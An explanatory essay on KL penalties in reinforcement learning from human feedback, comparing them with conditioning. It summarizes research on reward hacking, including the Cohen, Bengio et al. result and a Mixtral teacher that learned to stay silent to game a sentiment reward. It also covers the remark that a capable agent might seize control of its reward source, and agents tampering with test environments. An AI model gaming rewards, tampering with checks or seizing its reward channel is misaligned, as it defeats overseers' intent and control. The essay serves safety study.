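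Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π\* has the form of a Bayesian update, which multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence for each possibility and rescales the result. For example, if β is 1 and the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability, and π\* is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive keeps half its weight before rescaling. Training then adjusts the network toward the distribution closest to π\* among those it can represent, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

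This view also explains why the penalty is needed even when the reward is perfect. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so a manager who asked for 50 sales letters would get the same letter 50 times. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and attribute the method's success more to staying near a sensible target distribution than to maximizing reward.

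### Large and small values of β

Suppose the base model assigns probability to only three kinds of quarter, and the reward is reported growth in percentage points. The last row shows conditioning on growth for comparison.

| | No growth | Promotion (+3%) | Forged orders (+40%) | Distance from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0 nats |
| β = 100 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 1.5% | 0.001 nats |
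| β = 10 | 29.3% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 0.86 nats |
| β = 5 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 95.5% | 4.2 nats |
| Conditioned on growth | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0.69 nats |

A large β leaves the prior almost unchanged, while a small one approaches pure optimization. Training with β = 10 moves the model about as far as conditioning does, yet makes forgery 16 times as common. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but not in which direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also makes this point.

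The Outcome Pump's steep setting, in which the chance of escaping a reset grew tenfold every 10 meters, has the same mathematical form, with a reward of one point per meter and β at about 4.3.

The result changes if the reward is 1 for growth and 0 otherwise. Every quarter with growth then gets the same factor, so the promotion stays 49 times as likely as forgery at any β. As β approaches zero, the probability of a quarter without growth falls to zero and π\* approaches the prior conditioned on growth, so the penalized method can in principle reproduce conditioning when the reward is pass-or-fail.

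Dymetman explains why it often doesn't in practice. A real network can't represent the conditioned prior exactly, so training can only approximate it. In a toy example with five outputs, three of which pass, conditioning would give the passing outputs probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate approximation nearly keeps these proportions but fails 7% of the time. Another fails only 2% of the time but produces a single output 88% of the time. When β is small enough, training selects the second. If training similarly concentrates on one way of growing, the manager's 2% risk of forgery could become almost 0% or almost 100%, depending on whether that way involves forgery.

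### What an unsure predictor permits

The penalty also measures distance from the base model's predictions of the staff's behavior, not from their actual behavior. Suppose the staff would never forge an order, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives forgery a 0.1% chance. A trained model that matches these predictions, forging orders 0.1% of the time, is at zero distance from the base model but infinitely far from the staff, who never forge them.

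Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show how far a reward-seeking agent could exploit such doubts. Their Theorem 1 concerns an ideal predictor ξ, which is the Solomonoff prior after it has learned from a record of trusted people's actions. Let U be a score between 0 and 1 for everything that happens up to some time, and let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose that an event E happens for the first time, after a history h. For any v below the best expected score available, there is then a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, whose expected score exceeds v and for which

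KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d

The constant d covers a little extra code, and ξ(h) is the probability the predictor gave to the history. The printed theorem has a looser bound, Δ/log 2, but the proof supports the tighter one given here. Once something new and easy to describe has happened, the agent can switch to nearly optimal behavior for a small, fixed penalty.

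The proof builds an impostor for every program in the predictor's mixture.

1. The impostor copies the original program until E happens. After that, it searches for a policy that scores above v and follows it.
2. The additional instructions take at most Δ bits, so the impostor starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of human data can separate them. Together, the impostors still hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E arrives.
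4. The predictor therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The logarithm of that ratio is the bound.

If Δ were 100 bits, the penalty would be at most 69 nats over the agent's lifetime. A developer who allowed 0.01 nats per token would reach that total after about 7,000 tokens. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or on how decent the people in the training data were.

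More data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also imitate people until such an event occurs and save its whole allowance for departing from the prior until then.

Unlike Christiano's argument about the same prior, the theorem doesn't require any program in the mixture to contain a scheming agent, because the search for reward comes from outside the predictor. The theorem is alarming only if nearly maximal scores are bad. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a very capable agent, which could score highest by seizing control of whatever provides its reward. The theorem proves only that a high-scoring policy exists close to the prior, and training might never find it.

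### A teacher that says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues had the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, play a student in a chat. A second copy, with a small trainable network added, played the teacher. After each student reply, another model scored the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as a reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the network's design kept the teacher's expected divergence from the base model within a total of 10 or 20 nats.

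With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. This led the student to do the same, and the student's empty replies counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more of these replies into the conversation. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all 10 to make empty replies more common.

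Most of the teacher's divergence from the base model came in its first few turns. Once a transcript contains several empty turns, the base model assigns a high probability to more of them, so further silence adds almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same limit on total divergence, empty turns stayed about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with a limit of 20. They advise developers to measure total divergence rather than divergence per token.

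GPT-3.5-turbo then compared the transcripts with conversations written by the untrained model. It preferred the 10-nat teacher in 15.3% of comparisons and the 20-nat teacher in 11.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge by later standards, but it is easy to recognize that a teacher who ignores a student is teaching badly.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was more than 10 nats from real teachers even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

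The experiment supports the claim that predictors assign too much probability to simple, strange behavior, and that training on rewards leads to that behavior. It doesn't test whether high-scoring behavior is generally simple; silence was a simple policy, but not because it scored well. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff prediction is unrealistic, and that their base model and training were too weak to test the theorem directly.

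Neural networks can also make the opposite mistake and be too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. The networks should have been least certain in situations unlike the demonstrations, but their uncertainty there fell to almost nothing. A penalty based on such a network discourages any departure from what may be a bad guess, and training with it became slow and unstable. So an actual base model might allow less odd behavior than the ideal predictor does, but its confidence wouldn't be evidence that it predicted people's behavior correctly.

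### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose basing the penalty on how far the system departs from a pessimistic imitator. This imitator keeps every model of the demonstrators that is still reasonably likely, and assigns each action the *lowest* probability that any of these models gives it.

| | Promotion | Nothing new | Forged orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
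| Account B | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Account C | 55% | 43% | 2% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 40% | 0% |

The bottom row adds up to only 90%. The imitator uses the other 10% to ask a person for help.

If the true account has not been dropped, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the staff would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the staff, and an act the staff would never commit stays impossible. A suitable rule for dropping accounts keeps the true one forever with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda shows that the chance of asking for help tends to zero over time.

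Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think several models trained separately might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Staying close to human conduct may also limit what a superhuman system can achieve. At a company where staff sometimes forge orders, every plausible account of their behavior gives forgery some probability, so pessimism wouldn't rule out forgery.

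### The same ten nats spent by conditioning

Conditioning on a target T with a probability of one in 22,000 also moves the distribution 10 nats from the prior, by the formula −ln P(T), but the two methods change the distribution in different ways.

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every surviving outcome by the same factor, 22,000. A disaster with a prior probability of one in a billion can therefore rise to at most about one in 45,000. The quantilizer has a similar cap. A KL budget limits only the average logarithm of these factors, so an optimizer can apply an enormous factor to one outcome and change the others far less. With a budget of 10 nats, it can raise the probability of that disaster to about 52%.

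Conditioning also involves no search for the highest-scoring use of the nats. Someone who asks for a conversation in which the student sounds cheerful would probably get an ordinary kind teacher, because kind teachers are much more common in the prior than silent ones. They would get a silent teacher if they instead demanded a total score that only a silent teacher can reach. Trying thousands of targets and keeping whichever scores best would also reintroduce the search.

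The predictor's uncertainty also affects conditioning, because an improbable target magnifies small errors in the prior. Consider a company where forgery never happens, but the model gives it a 0.1% chance. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 500, forgery would appear in a third of the quarters after conditioning on tripled sales.

### Errors with heavy tails

A tight KL budget can fail even when the base model is accurate, if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true value plus an error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that when rewards under the base model have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

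For example, suppose the chance that the error in the reward exceeds t is 1/t². An error above one million then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise matches the prior gains more than 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the prior of only about 0.00015 nats. The policy is no more useful, since nearly all its outputs are the same as before. If the reward instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would require a divergence of 50 nats.

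Conditioning fails similarly when the target is extreme. If reported growth is real growth plus an occasional error from a misplaced decimal point, a report of growth above 100,000% almost certainly contains such an error, and the branch's real growth was probably about average. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, both conditioning and penalized training can make the true value as high as one likes.

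To find out which case applies to language models, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for strange texts with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time would have diverged from its base model by 13.35 nats and raised its average reward by less than 0.03 points.

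This eases the worry about sudden, enormous errors, but it doesn't show that errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a light-tailed case in which the measurement is exact for exceptional outputs and noisy for typical ones, so the highest scores go to typical outputs that happened to have large errors. They suspect that a dependence like this explains why strong training on reward models has lowered true quality in other experiments, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

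Hubinger and colleagues report that training with an explicit penalty for moving away from the prior achieved a higher measured reward than stopping training early at the same distance, but no more of what the developers actually wanted.

### Who still uses the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used this penalty. Published methods have since differed on whether to use it, largely depending on how much developers trust the reward.

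The penalty remains standard when a learned model supplies the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says RLHF typically includes it, because a model trained on the reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. In image generation, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that severe exploitation of the reward usually came with large, unstable divergences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the latest trained model. This worked better than a weaker penalty, though each replacement lets the model move further from the original prior.

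Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway, and rewards it only for answers that a rule can check. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, in a direct comparison, a penalty with β = 0.001 pulled the model back toward its reference in the second stage of training and stalled its progress on competition mathematics. The released models therefore used no penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of similar projects, lists several others that left out the penalty and two that kept it and still improved substantially.

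Some developers vary the penalty by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. *MemHarness* (2026) uses a penalty weight of β = 0.01 for agents that shop online and do simulated household tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) removes the penalty throughout, even in the stage where another model scores the responses. These papers do not show what the leading closed laboratories do.

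Optimization is still limited without the penalty, because training starts from an existing model and common algorithms limit the size of each update. But the objective no longer favors normal ways of earning the reward over strange ones. This matters little when the reward is for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, but much more when it is for a quarter's reported sales.

Developers can instead write constraints into the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs without a KL penalty. In the run on tool use, an agent that causes a side effect nobody requested loses any positive reward, and one that tries to tamper with the test environment gets a negative score. A rule against unrequested side effects covers many cases, but someone still has to define those side effects and check for them, which the manager hoped to avoid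 by relying on the prior.
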